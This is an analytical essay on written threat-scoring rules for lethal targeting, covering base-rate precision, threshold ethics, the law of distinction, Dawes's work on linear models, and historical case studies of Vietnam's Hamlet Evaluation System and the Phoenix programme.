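# Rule-based threat scoring: the problems of writing criteria for who may be killed

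## What a threat score is and what the law asks of it

A threat score is a number meant to express how dangerous a person is. Soldiers, police officers and border officials have used such numbers to decide whom to question, search, detain or kill. The number comes from a scoring rule, a written procedure that gives points for listed facts about a person, combines the points, and sets what action follows from the result. The law of war requires whoever orders an attack to judge that the person targeted is a fighter and not a civilian. Where a score may lead to an attack, it stands in for that judgement.

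### The parts of a scoring rule

A criterion is one fact or sign that the rule checks for, such as a rifle on a person's shoulder. Its weight is the number of points it adds to or subtracts from the score. The threshold is the score at which the rule changes what happens to the person. Most criteria are proxies, observable signs of something that matters but that nobody can see. For instance, a drone crew cannot see whether a man belongs to an armed group, but it can see that he is travelling at night.

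Weights come either from people or from data. People chose the weights in the American airport checklist for nervous behaviour, whereas Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza, learned its weights from examples. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes drew the same distinction between "proper" and "improper" linear models. In a proper model, a statistician fits the weights so that the total predicts a known outcome as well as possible. In an improper one, the weights come from intuition, or are all equal, or are even random. A hand-written scoring rule is improper in this technical sense. Fitting requires many past cases with known outcomes, and Dawes estimated that fitted weights do better than equal ones only when there are 15 or 20 cases for every criterion. An army with no list of people whom it has established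 to be fighters or civilians cannot fit weights, so its officers or analysts write them.

Those weights are based on the beliefs of the people who wrote them. Stanley (2016) made this point in *Eight Problems With Police “Threat Scores”* about Beware, a commercial program that produced threat scores for the police in Fresno, California. He wrote that unless such a program learns from data, it will "do no more than reflect its creators' understanding of the world".

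Suppose a rule assigns 3 points for carrying a weapon, 2 for contact with a known member of an armed group, and 1 for travelling at night, with a threshold of 5. A shepherd carries a rifle to guard against thieves and sometimes phones a cousin who has joined the group. A commander of the same group owns no weapon, stays at home, and runs his unit by telephone.

| Person | Weapon | Contact | Night travel | Score | Score if contact counts only 1 |
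|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 (flagged) | 4 (not flagged) |
| Commander | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 (not flagged) | 1 (not flagged) |

The rule flags the shepherd but not the commander. Cutting the weight for contact from 2 to 1 puts the shepherd below the threshold, though nothing about him has changed. The cut also makes night travel indispensable, which the rule's author may not have intended. Under the original weights, night travel makes no difference to anybody, because an armed person in contact with a member reaches 5 without it and no one else reaches 5 with it. After the cut, only a person who shows all three signs reaches the threshold. The weight assigned to a criterion is therefore a poor guide to how much the criterion matters in practice.

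Addition also lets one sign make up for the weakness of another. A call to a relative is weak evidence, and the rifle adds the missing 3 points without making the call any more suspicious. With a threshold of 4, an armed man out at night would qualify without ever having spoken to a member. Dawes wrote that adding works well when a higher value on each criterion points in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Weapons often don't meet this condition. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) describe an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp. He may belong to the group, or he may carry the weapon to defend himself in a lawless district. Where most households own a rifle, the 3 points mostly reflect where a man lives.

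The commander is a harder problem, and new weights will not solve it. The rule records the same signs for the shepherd as for the commander, plus a rifle. As long as no weight is negative, the shepherd's score will be at least as high as the commander's. Any threshold low enough to include the commander will also include the shepherd and everyone else who has ever phoned a member, including parents, creditors and the man who repairs the generator. The rule's author could rank the commander above the shepherd only by subtracting points for carrying a weapon, which would be absurd. The commander matters because other people act on his orders, and the rule has no criterion for that.

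Information is also lost before any points are added, because a criterion is usually marked yes or no, while the intelligence behind it is a matter of degree. Voss (2025), an American intelligence officer writing on international humanitarian law, pointed out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that US intelligence agencies' standards use "likely" for probabilities as low as 55%. Drawing on Richard Heuer's work on the psychology of analysts, she also described a "best guess" habit, in which people tend to accept or reject uncertain evidence as a whole. A list of yes-or-no criteria forces the same choice. If an analyst thinks it 55% likely that the voice on the shepherd's phone belongs to a member, the shepherd still receives the full 2 points rather than 1.1, for a total of 5 rather than 4.1.

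### How many of the flagged people are fighters

Even a rule with sensible criteria can flag mostly civilians when fighters are rare in the population. Suppose a district of 100,000 people has 1,000 fighters, a base rate of 1%, and the rule flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The resulting list has 900 fighters and 4,950 civilians, or 5,850 people in total. The rule's precision, the share of people on the list who are fighters, is about 15%, and the other 85% are false positives. The rule also misses 100 fighters.

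The general formula, with *h* for the share of fighters that the rule finds, *f* for the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, and *b* for the base rate, is:

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The rule sorts 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its owner could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, but a rule that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. To raise precision to 50%, the author would have to cut the number of wrongly flagged civilians from 4,950 to 900, an error rate of about 0.9%. For a precision of 90%, the rule could wrongly flag only 100 civilians, about one in a thousand. Proxies as loose as night travel or a telephone contact are unlikely to come close to that rate.

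In a group of 2,000 people of whom half are fighters, the same rule would flag 900 fighters and 50 civilians, a precision of about 95%. A rule that works at the gate of a training camp can therefore fail in a nearby market town, even with the same criteria, weights and threshold. In most wars the base rate, the share of people who are fighters, is a guess, so users can learn which situation they are in only through validation, which means testing the verdicts against independent knowledge of who was a threat.

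### Where to put the threshold

Raising the threshold spares some civilians but also misses some fighters. Facts about the district can't determine how many missed fighters to accept for each civilian spared, so whoever sets the threshold makes a moral choice, whether or not they see it as one.

Decision theory makes the choice explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a fighter, C_FP the cost of a false positive (here, a wrongful killing) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a fighter left alone). To attack carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, since the attack is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. To hold back carries an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Attacking has the lower expected cost only if

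*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Someone who considers the two errors equally bad may attack when the probability that the target is a fighter is above 50%, while someone who considers a wrongful killing nine times as bad as a missed fighter needs a probability above 90%. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio that a decision implies. In the district above, a flagged person has about a 15% probability of being a fighter, so an officer who attacks because of the flag alone acts as though letting one fighter go were at least five and a half times as bad as killing one civilian. Few officers would endorse that ratio, but the rule, threshold and population together imply it.

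Schmitt and Schauss derive a closely related inequality from legal analysis. In their scheme, an attack on an uncertain target is lawful when the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. This reduces to the cost formula if a strike is equally likely to kill whoever is there and killing a real fighter is certain to have the desired effect. Schmitt and Schauss name no threshold, and they warn that using their formulae as mechanical calculations "would badly distort our intent". They think commanders have a sense of how much a target matters but cannot put a figure on it.

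The formula requires a probability, but a score of 5 is not one until someone has checked how many people with 5 points turned out to be fighters. The formula also allows only two options, attack or do nothing, when a commander may be able to watch for another day, ask for a second source or make an arrest. It omits bystanders, whom the law covers under the separate rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Nor does it account for the fact that mistaken attacks harm people in the district, while the officer who sets C_FP lives elsewhere.

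Some philosophers and lawyers also reject the assumption that the two errors can be weighed against each other at a fixed rate. Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, holds that killing is morally worse than letting die, so it is worse to kill an innocent person by mistake than to spare by mistake a dangerous person who may go on to kill. He therefore requires, at a minimum, that the attacker reasonably believe the person is a lawful target, on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary. Above that minimum, the certainty required rises steeply as the target's military importance falls, so a suspected insurgent leader might be open to attack on a reasonable belief, while attacking a suspected clerk might require near-certainty. Schmitt and Schauss also let the required certainty vary with the target's value, but they object that Haque brings ideas from outside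 the law into it. On either view, a single cut-off for everybody is wrong because it requires the same certainty about the clerk as about the leader.

### Who may be attacked

A rule that scored danger perfectly would still not settle the legal question, because dangerousness is not the legal test. Under the principle of distinction, codified in Article 48 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish between civilians and combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but, according to *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), applies the distinction as a binding rule.

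Civilians are people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to an organised armed group. Under Article 51(3) they lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that prepared the first drafts of the Protocol, proposed a definition in its Interpretive Guidance of 2009, with three tests that an act must pass together:

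- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation.** A direct causal link must run from the act to that harm.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

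All three tests concern acts, whereas the criteria in the invented rule mostly describe circumstances. The shepherd has harmed nobody with his rifle. His call to his cousin has no causal link to any attack, or at least none that the rule could reveal, and adding points for contact does not establish one. Acts can be ambiguous too. Schmitt and Schauss mention a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be about to bury a bomb in it. But there the observer is at least uncertain about what the person is doing, which is what the tests concern.

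A person can also be a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group, but lawyers disagree about what membership means. The ICRC holds that only members with a "continuous combat function", whose lasting role in the group involves fighting, may be attacked at any time. It counts other members as civilians for this purpose, and an opponent may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The United States, a number of other states, and Schmitt and Schauss hold that any member may be attacked for membership alone, except medical and religious personnel. On this broader view, strong evidence that a man belongs to the group is enough, so a score only has to estimate membership. On the ICRC's view, it must also estimate whether he fights or has another role, such as keeping the accounts. A rule built from phone contacts is weakest at making that distinction, because members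 who don't fight also make calls.

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Read literally, this would forbid almost every attack on a person out of uniform, and Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never behaved as if it did. The delegates who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 debated more precise wording but did not settle how much doubt was enough. Britain's military manual gives the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The ICRC's guidance, as Voss quotes it, rejects comparison with the strict standard of a criminal trial and uses instead the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is stricter and requires an attacker who has even slight doubt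 to call for more information, which a points total does not provide for.

American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used the term "positive identification", which the rules of engagement defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. In 2013 the Obama administration announced a stricter policy of "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Both were operational standards. The Pentagon took a harder line on the law itself. The 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, quoted in Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*, stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". According to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, one reason the manual gave was that fighters would exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians, which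 would increase the risk to those civilians.

On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and announced, in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". Military lawyers were divided. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a well-meant mistake that could endanger both groups. In another commentary under the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* heading, a practitioner made a narrower but strong objection. He argued that because some doubt almost always exists, a legal adviser must now tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian but cannot tell them what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption.

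States have repeatedly declined to put a number on how much doubt forbids an attack. Anyone who writes a scoring rule with a threshold of 5 sets such a number, and a tired officer who sees it on the form may easily mistake it for the legal standard.

A presumption also depends on staff who gather the information that could confirm or defeat it. Early in 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, argued against cuts to its civilian-protection staff of 16. In a memo, the command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification", according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left only a handful of people in the wider programme, though ProPublica reported that the department might soon revive part of it.

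### The case for writing the criteria down

None of this makes unwritten judgement safer. An officer without a scoring rule also relies on proxies, weighs them and applies a threshold, but does so privately and perhaps differently from one day to the next. Written criteria treat like cases alike, and an investigator can examine them afterwards.

Amos Guiora, a law professor who served as a legal adviser in the Israeli army, argues from experience for using a checklist. In *Targeted Killing*, he recounts an incident, with details altered, in which a commander telephoned him at three in the morning. Ten soldiers lay in ambush, a man was walking towards them, and the commander wanted to know within minutes whether he could lawfully order them to fire. Guiora worked through a checklist he had prepared beforehand on his own initiative. He considered who the target was, whether the man's appearance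 matched what the source had told the case officer, whether the source might have a grudge, and whether the soldiers could detain the man instead. He accepted that the danger was grave and that detention was not feasible, but he was not convinced that this was the man the source had described, and he said no. He believes that without the checklist he would have jumped from issue to issue under the pressure and given the case officer's report too much weight.

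Guiora then proposed that all such decisions follow set criteria. Decision-makers would check whether the human source is reliable, whether the attack described is feasible, whether the information is timely, and whether a second source confirms it. They would also establish the target's exact role, because he considered a planner of suicide bombings a legitimate target at all times, but a bomber only while operationally engaged.

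Guiora's method differs from a scoring rule because it does not add the answers into a total. Doubt about the man's identity was enough to stop the attack, however high the answers on danger and urgency, whereas under an additive rule those answers could have outweighed it. Guiora does not report who the man turned out to be, so his story shows that the checklist produced an orderly decision, but not that it produced the right one. Written criteria make it possible to review such decisions, but by his account no senior officer reviewed this one afterwards, and he recalls no meetings during his service, from 1986 to 2004, at which anyone analysed the costs and benefits of particular counterterrorism measures.

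The company behind Beware kept its formula confidential, and Stanley objected that outsiders therefore couldn't check which data went into a score or whether the weights made sense. He also expected officers who had used unnecessary force to cite the score as proof that they had acted reasonably.

The best evidence for simple written rules comes from Dawes. In five studies, he compared the predictions of crude linear formulas with those of human judges, including clinical psychologists, graduate students and a university admissions committee. For each study, he and Bernard Corrigan generated ten thousand formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each criterion raised or lowered the score. They then tried a formula that weighted every criterion equally. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none.

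| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Random weights (average) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | .28 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 |

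Random weights matched or beat the average judge every time, and equal weights always beat both. Dawes thought this was because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. He repeats a phrase from his earlier work with Corrigan, that "the whole trick" is to know which variables to look at and then to know how to add. He also cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula combining the individual features they had recorded did.

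One of his examples concerns weapons. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and civil-liberties and minority groups opposed it. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve and separately asked ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city adopted it. Writing down the criteria had separated a question of values from a question of fact, which both sides had been arguing about as if they were one question.

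This is a serious argument, and anyone who would replace a scoring rule with an experienced officer's instinct has to answer it. But it applies to threat scores only if the criteria are well chosen, which is hard to do. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes, describes this as choosing scores with "some validity for predicting the outcome". Equal weights on bad proxies give consistent but bad answers, and they would not supply the missing criterion that let the commander escape. If anything, Dawes's results suggest that the author of a rule would do better to work on the criteria than to keep adjusting the weights.

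His measure of success is also better suited to ranking people than to deciding whom to kill. A correlation reflects how well a formula puts people in order, and Dawes defended it on the ground that most social choices are comparative. A university, for example, has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants for them. There is no fixed number of attacks to carry out, and somebody comes top of the ranking even in a district with no fighters. Small changes in weights barely alter the order of a whole population, as he showed, but they can move an individual across a threshold, as happened to the shepherd. A correlation of .48, though far better than the admissions committee's .19, still leaves more than three quarters of the variation in the faculty ratings unexplained. Dawes acknowledged this but didn't consider it an objection, because the alternative was worse. He was probably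 right about admissions, but people deciding whether to kill someone can also choose to do nothing.

Finally, each of the five studies had a known outcome for testing the formula: a fuller diagnosis, a year's grades, a faculty rating, or a value that the experimenters had assigned. Dawes also recommended simple formulas where nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people know roughly which criteria matter and in which direction. That is reasonable for choosing graduate students, but his evidence does not cover such cases. For a threat score, the outcome is whether the person was a fighter, and after a strike that becomes known only if someone investigates using information that did not come from the score. If an army records everyone killed above the threshold as an enemy, its rule will always appear correct, even when the person was not a fighter.

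## Vietnam: scored hamlets and monthly quotas of suspects

During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese officials gave nearly every hamlet in South Vietnam a security score, which influenced where aircraft dropped their bombs. The score rated places rather than individuals, but a low score put everyone in the hamlet at greater risk. Officials also kept a computer file of suspected members of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgency in the south. The tapes of both systems survive, so researchers have been able to examine them case by case.

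### How a hamlet got its score

Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, American advisers in South Vietnam's districts graded each hamlet from A for the most secure to E for the least, based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, and the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective system. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the firm's method from the surviving tapes and from uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair. From July 1969, district advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions, some monthly and others quarterly, working with South Vietnamese district and province chiefs. They gathered information by visiting hamlets and interviewing residents.

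The questions covered much more than fighting. The military's description of the computer files, dated January 1972 and preserved with the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) Basic Master File, 1969*, lists 19 topics. Some concerned the insurgents, such as their nearby bases, their attacks and the taxes they collected. Others concerned clinics, schools, land ownership and access to motor vehicles. A poor hamlet without a school could therefore get a lower rating, and air planners later read low ratings as a sign of insurgent strength.

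For each topic, the computer began by treating all five letters as equally likely. It then revised the probabilities after each answer by Bayes's rule:

new probability of a letter = (old probability × chance of this answer in a hamlet of that letter) / (sum of the same product over all five letters)

In an example with two questions and invented figures, the adviser reports that no insurgents entered the hamlet this month and that the hamlet chief sleeps at home.

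| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "no insurgents entered" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the first answer | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Chance of "the chief sleeps at home" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both answers | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The computer gave each grade points, from 5 for A down to 1 for E, and took the average weighted by the final probabilities. In the example the average is 4.19, which rounds to 4, or B.

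The chances in the second and fourth rows work like the weights in a points system. If another officer believed that chiefs almost never sleep at home except in the safest hamlets, and put the fourth row at 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the same two answers would produce 4.53 and the hamlet would get an A. The method also treats each answer as independent evidence. A chief who sleeps elsewhere probably does so because insurgents enter at night, so the two questions partly measure the same thing, and the calculation counts it twice.

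The designers got the actual probabilities by surveying military officers in the field, who were asked to estimate the figures for one of the topics. According to a working-paper version of *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016), the estimates varied widely, and the probabilities often failed to add up to one. John Penquite, the system's architect, said he had changed his mind about expertise on Vietnam: "There are no experts." His team threw out estimates more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. A question that counted towards several topics could have different probabilities for each.

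Averaging can cancel out individual errors, as Dawes's results with crude formulas suggest, but only if the officers' guesses scatter around the truth. To test that, the designers would have needed a set of hamlets whose real condition they knew, and they do not appear to have had one. The formula looked more scientific than the old letter grades, but its decimal probabilities still came from officers' impressions.

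Advisers often lacked an answer, and could enter one code for "unknown/unable to judge" or another for a question that did not apply. If they left too many questions on a topic unanswered, the computer marked that topic N, for "not evaluated", and a decision table settled how the gap affected the broader ratings. This was more careful than counting a missing answer as a good or bad sign. But advisers probably knew least about the hamlets they could not safely visit, so the gaps would have been most common where the rating mattered most. If the answer to one particular question showed that the Viet Cong controlled the hamlet, the computer marked it V and calculated no score, regardless of the other answers. According to Dell and Querubin, such hamlets made up about 3% of the monthly records.

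### Rounding

The computer rounded each of the 19 topic scores to a whole number, then merged them two or three at a time, in several stages, until one remained. When it merged two, it averaged them and rounded down. The consulting firm had run out of time before it considered how to combine the scores, and Dell and Querubin report that the rules were put together hastily.

Repeated rounding can reverse the order of two hamlets. Suppose one hamlet scores 3.50 on each of two topics. Both scores round to 4, so the result is 4, or B. A second hamlet scores 4.49 and 3.49, which round to 4 and 3. Their average is 3.5, which the computer rounds down to 3, or C. The second hamlet gets the lower rating even though it is almost a full point better on one topic and only a hundredth of a point worse on the other.

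Nobody could have spotted this at the time, because the computer neither printed nor saved the unrounded scores. For each hamlet, military planners received only the final whole number, so they could not tell whether a B hamlet and a C hamlet differed greatly or hardly at all.

The system's designers built it to measure how well the government controlled the countryside. The air force also used it to select targets, though planners had not asked for a tool to do this. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most attacks in advance, according to a quota of flights. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions to assign an aircraft to a target. As the air war grew, the military shortened this procedure so that planners could assign more flights. Planners considered a hamlet's score along with the position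 of friendly troops, enemy movements and regional goals, and the score counted for more when they had little specific information about the hamlet.

### What happened just below the line

Dell and Querubin later used the hidden decimals to measure the effects of bombing. Such effects are usually hard to measure because air forces bomb places where an insurgency is already growing, so a later rise in insurgent activity might have happened anyway. But hamlets just below a rounding threshold were, on average, much like those just above it, so the threshold caused any difference in bombing between the two groups, almost as a lottery would have.

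They compared about 12,200 hamlets in roughly 2,260 villages between 1970 and 1972, counting each hamlet once, when it first came near a threshold. Before the score came out, hamlets just above and just below a threshold had similar levels of bombing and insurgent activity and broadly similar economies. Insurgent attacks on troops had been similar in both groups as far back as 1964. Advisers could hardly have raised a favoured hamlet's score past a threshold, because they did not know the probabilities and the calculation needed a mainframe.

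In the quarter after the scores came out, air or artillery fire struck in or near the inhabited parts of hamlets more often if they had scored just below a threshold than just above it. The share of months with a strike was 5.4 percentage points higher, against an average of 28%, or about one extra month of bombardment per quarter for every six hamlets just below the threshold. Over the whole period until the American withdrawal, the difference was 4.4 points against an average of 26%. There was no such difference in 1969, when the computer already calculated the scores but nobody passed them on to planners, which is strong evidence that the published scores themselves caused the extra strikes.

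The size of the jump varied with the letter.

| Threshold | Chance of a strike in a month, just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | about 5% | about 10% |
| B and C | about 25% | about 30% |
| C and D | about 50% | about 50% |
| D and E | about 55% | nearly 75% |

A trivial difference in the underlying score doubled the risk at the boundary between A and B. Dell and Querubin suggest that planners more often gave the higher-scoring hamlets the benefit of the doubt.

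Any cut-off will separate some cases that are nearly equal. The Hamlet Evaluation System made this worse by rounding scores to whole numbers, which hid how close a hamlet was to the cut-off, so nobody knew when to look again. Whoever chose to round the scores had in effect also made the moral choice of where to set thresholds for bombing.

### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin then asked whether life changed in the hamlets that suffered more bombing because of the rounding. They divided the difference in each outcome at the threshold by the difference in bombing to estimate the effect of bombing itself. The table shows the estimated effects of going from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the American war.

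| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Viet Cong extorting money from residents | 27% | +23 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
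| Local government collecting taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in civic organisations outside the insurgency | 29% | −13 |

American strategists had expected heavy bombing to deter villagers from helping the insurgents, or to drive them into cities where the government could control them. Dell and Querubin found neither effect. The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village, so an increase in them means that local people joined, not just that insurgents moved in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that bombing one place made its neighbours safer, and no clear effect on population growth, health care or youth organisations.

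The damage also affected later scores. Bombing reduced the estimated probability that a hamlet belonged to the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points in the quarter after it fell below a threshold. Worse security lowered the next score, which made further bombing more likely. The military's file description lists civilian casualties, property damage and refugees among the factors in a rating, so an air strike could presumably lower a hamlet's score even if no insurgent came near it. A planner who saw a hamlet fall from B to C and later to D might have concluded that the first low score was right.

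These estimates are less precise than they look in the table. The standard error for the guerrilla squads implies a 95% range from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates for attacks and civic organisations are just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The table describes a change in bombing about six times as large as the 4.4 points the thresholds produced, so it assumes that harm grows in proportion to bombing. The figures for strikes combine aircraft and artillery, but Dell and Querubin think aircraft account for most of the difference. The score had no detectable effect on ground troops.

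Most of the outcome data come from the same questionnaires that produced the scores. Advisers might have reported more insurgents after a strike to justify it, or fewer to show that it had worked. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other sources. Separate military records show more American operations and attacks over time near hamlets that were bombed more, which is consistent with worsening security there. In opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective against the insurgents. The surveys covered few hamlets, but they make it unlikely that biased reporting by advisers explains the whole pattern.

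The design also measures the effect of bombing only on hamlets that planners would have spared with a slightly higher score, which leaves out a large part of the air war. Where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its score. The results therefore apply to attacks made with little information, when a commander has most reason to rely on a score. They do not establish how often the system misjudged a hamlet, because nobody has an independent record of which hamlets supported the insurgents.

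Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a weaker method. They examined bombing in September 1969 and found that it increased an index of Viet Cong activity over the following months. To separate the effect of bombing from that of an existing insurgency, they used the index for July and August to predict where bombs would fall. Dell and Querubin object that a place with many insurgents in August would probably have had many in October even without bombing, so the method does not isolate the effect of the bombs. The objection is sound, but the earlier study may still have been right about the direction of the effect. Evidence from other wars is mixed. Jason Lyall (2009) found that Russian shelling of Chechen villages reduced later insurgent attacks.

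Dell and Querubin also compared 302 hamlets near the boundary between a region under the US Marines and one under the Army. The Marines put small units into villages and avoided heavy firepower, while the Army relied on it. Hamlets on the Marine side had fewer armed insurgents and fewer attacks, although the Viet Cong's political organisation was just as active there. The two services differed in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the thresholds, but it is consistent with it.

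### From hamlets to people

American rules of engagement let troops attack a village without warning if fire came from its vicinity. To judge individuals, soldiers relied on signs that nobody had listed. The historian Nick Turse, whom Dell and Querubin quote, wrote that villagers had to prove their innocence by not running, not walking in a certain way, and not standing still in a manner that looked unnatural. Signs that people show no matter what they do cannot distinguish enemies from civilians, and a rule built on them would flag everybody.

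The Phoenix programme, which the South Vietnamese government and its American advisers set up in 1968, aimed to be more selective. It targeted the Viet Cong "infrastructure", the party officials, tax collectors, organisers and other civilians who ran the insurgency's political side. Its founders had in mind roughly the sort of person described in the previous section, the invented commander who owns no weapon and works by telephone. Phoenix offices in the districts and provinces gathered names from police, soldiers, militia and village chiefs and compiled them into lists. Others used these lists to carry out the arrests and killings, and Phoenix recorded the results.

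Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, analysed the programme's final database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972 and records 73,712 suspects. Officials divided them into two classes. Class A covered full and probationary members of the People's Revolutionary Party, the communist party in the south, and anyone in a leadership or command post. Class B covered trained but voluntary members in supporting roles. The official word for removing a suspect was "neutralisation". Of the 49,756 people listed as neutralised, 22,215 (45%) had been captured, 15,438 (31%) were dead and 12,103 (24%) had defected.

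| Group (groups overlap) | People in the file | At large | Killed | Captured | Defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 43,645 | 42% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Class B | 29,790 | 18% | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| On the most wanted list | 24,285 | 65% | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| On no list beforehand | 25,588 | 0% | 24% | 43% | 33% |

These percentages can't be read as success rates, because analysts entered a living suspect mainly when he was important. The share of most-wanted suspects still at large therefore reflects who went into the file as well as who escaped. The table does show that half of the people the programme counted as neutralised belonged to Class B, and only about a fifth were full party members. Douglass cautions that this may simply reflect the makeup of the insurgency, which must have had many more helpers than leaders.

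### When the count became the goal

Phoenix's managers set monthly quotas for neutralisations, and local offices had to report results against them. A district office might spend three months looking for the local party secretary and, if it succeeded, report one neutralisation. A single sweep through a market might produce ten arrests of people who had carried rice or attended meetings. Each of those arrests counted as much towards the quota as neutralising the secretary, so an official under pressure would prefer the sweep, and he could meet the quota that way without falsifying his reports.

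An official can also meet the quota by changing how the dead are labeled. After a fight between militia and guerrillas, someone can record the same body as a soldier or as a member of the infrastructure, and only the second counts toward the quota. If the man had no file while he was alive, nobody has anything to check the entry against.

The database shows there was ample opportunity for this. Officials entered about 65% of its suspects only after their death, capture or defection. Slightly more than half of the people neutralised had not been on any list before. By the percentages in the table, about 6,100 of the dead, or roughly two in five, were in that group. Douglass sorted the killings and arrests by their features. One of the main differences he found was between operations connected with police and intelligence work and cases that were reported to the programme after other forces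 had dealt with the suspect.

That shows that officials often classified people after the event, but not that the classifications were false or that quotas caused them. Douglass traced one late entry to an interrogation report. To Van Xiem, a party official from the north, defected in March 1971. The security forces had never heard of him, and his record went into the database four days later. His interrogation produced 30 pages and the names of 52 other people, so he was evidently a real member of the organisation. But he was alive to confirm who he was. When someone had been killed, the label depended on captured papers, informers or the word of those who had shot him.

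The US Army's count of enemy dead created the same temptation on a larger scale. Dell and Querubin treat that count as unreliable because it mixed civilians with insurgents and units exaggerated it. Turse reports that in 1970 the Army's general counsel looked into whether the emphasis on body counts encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. This effect is more serious than false labelling, since a unit that needs bodies may kill people it would otherwise have left alone. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues later found that similar incentives in Colombia had led to civilian deaths.

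William Colby, who ran the American side of the pacification effort from late 1968 to 1971 and later headed the CIA, defended Phoenix before Congress and in his books. He admitted that abuses had occurred but denied that Phoenix was an assassination programme. He described it as intelligence and police work meant to replace indiscriminate force with action against known individuals, and said that most of the dead had been killed in ordinary military operations. Other defenders have pointed out that killing suspects meant losing any information they could have provided.

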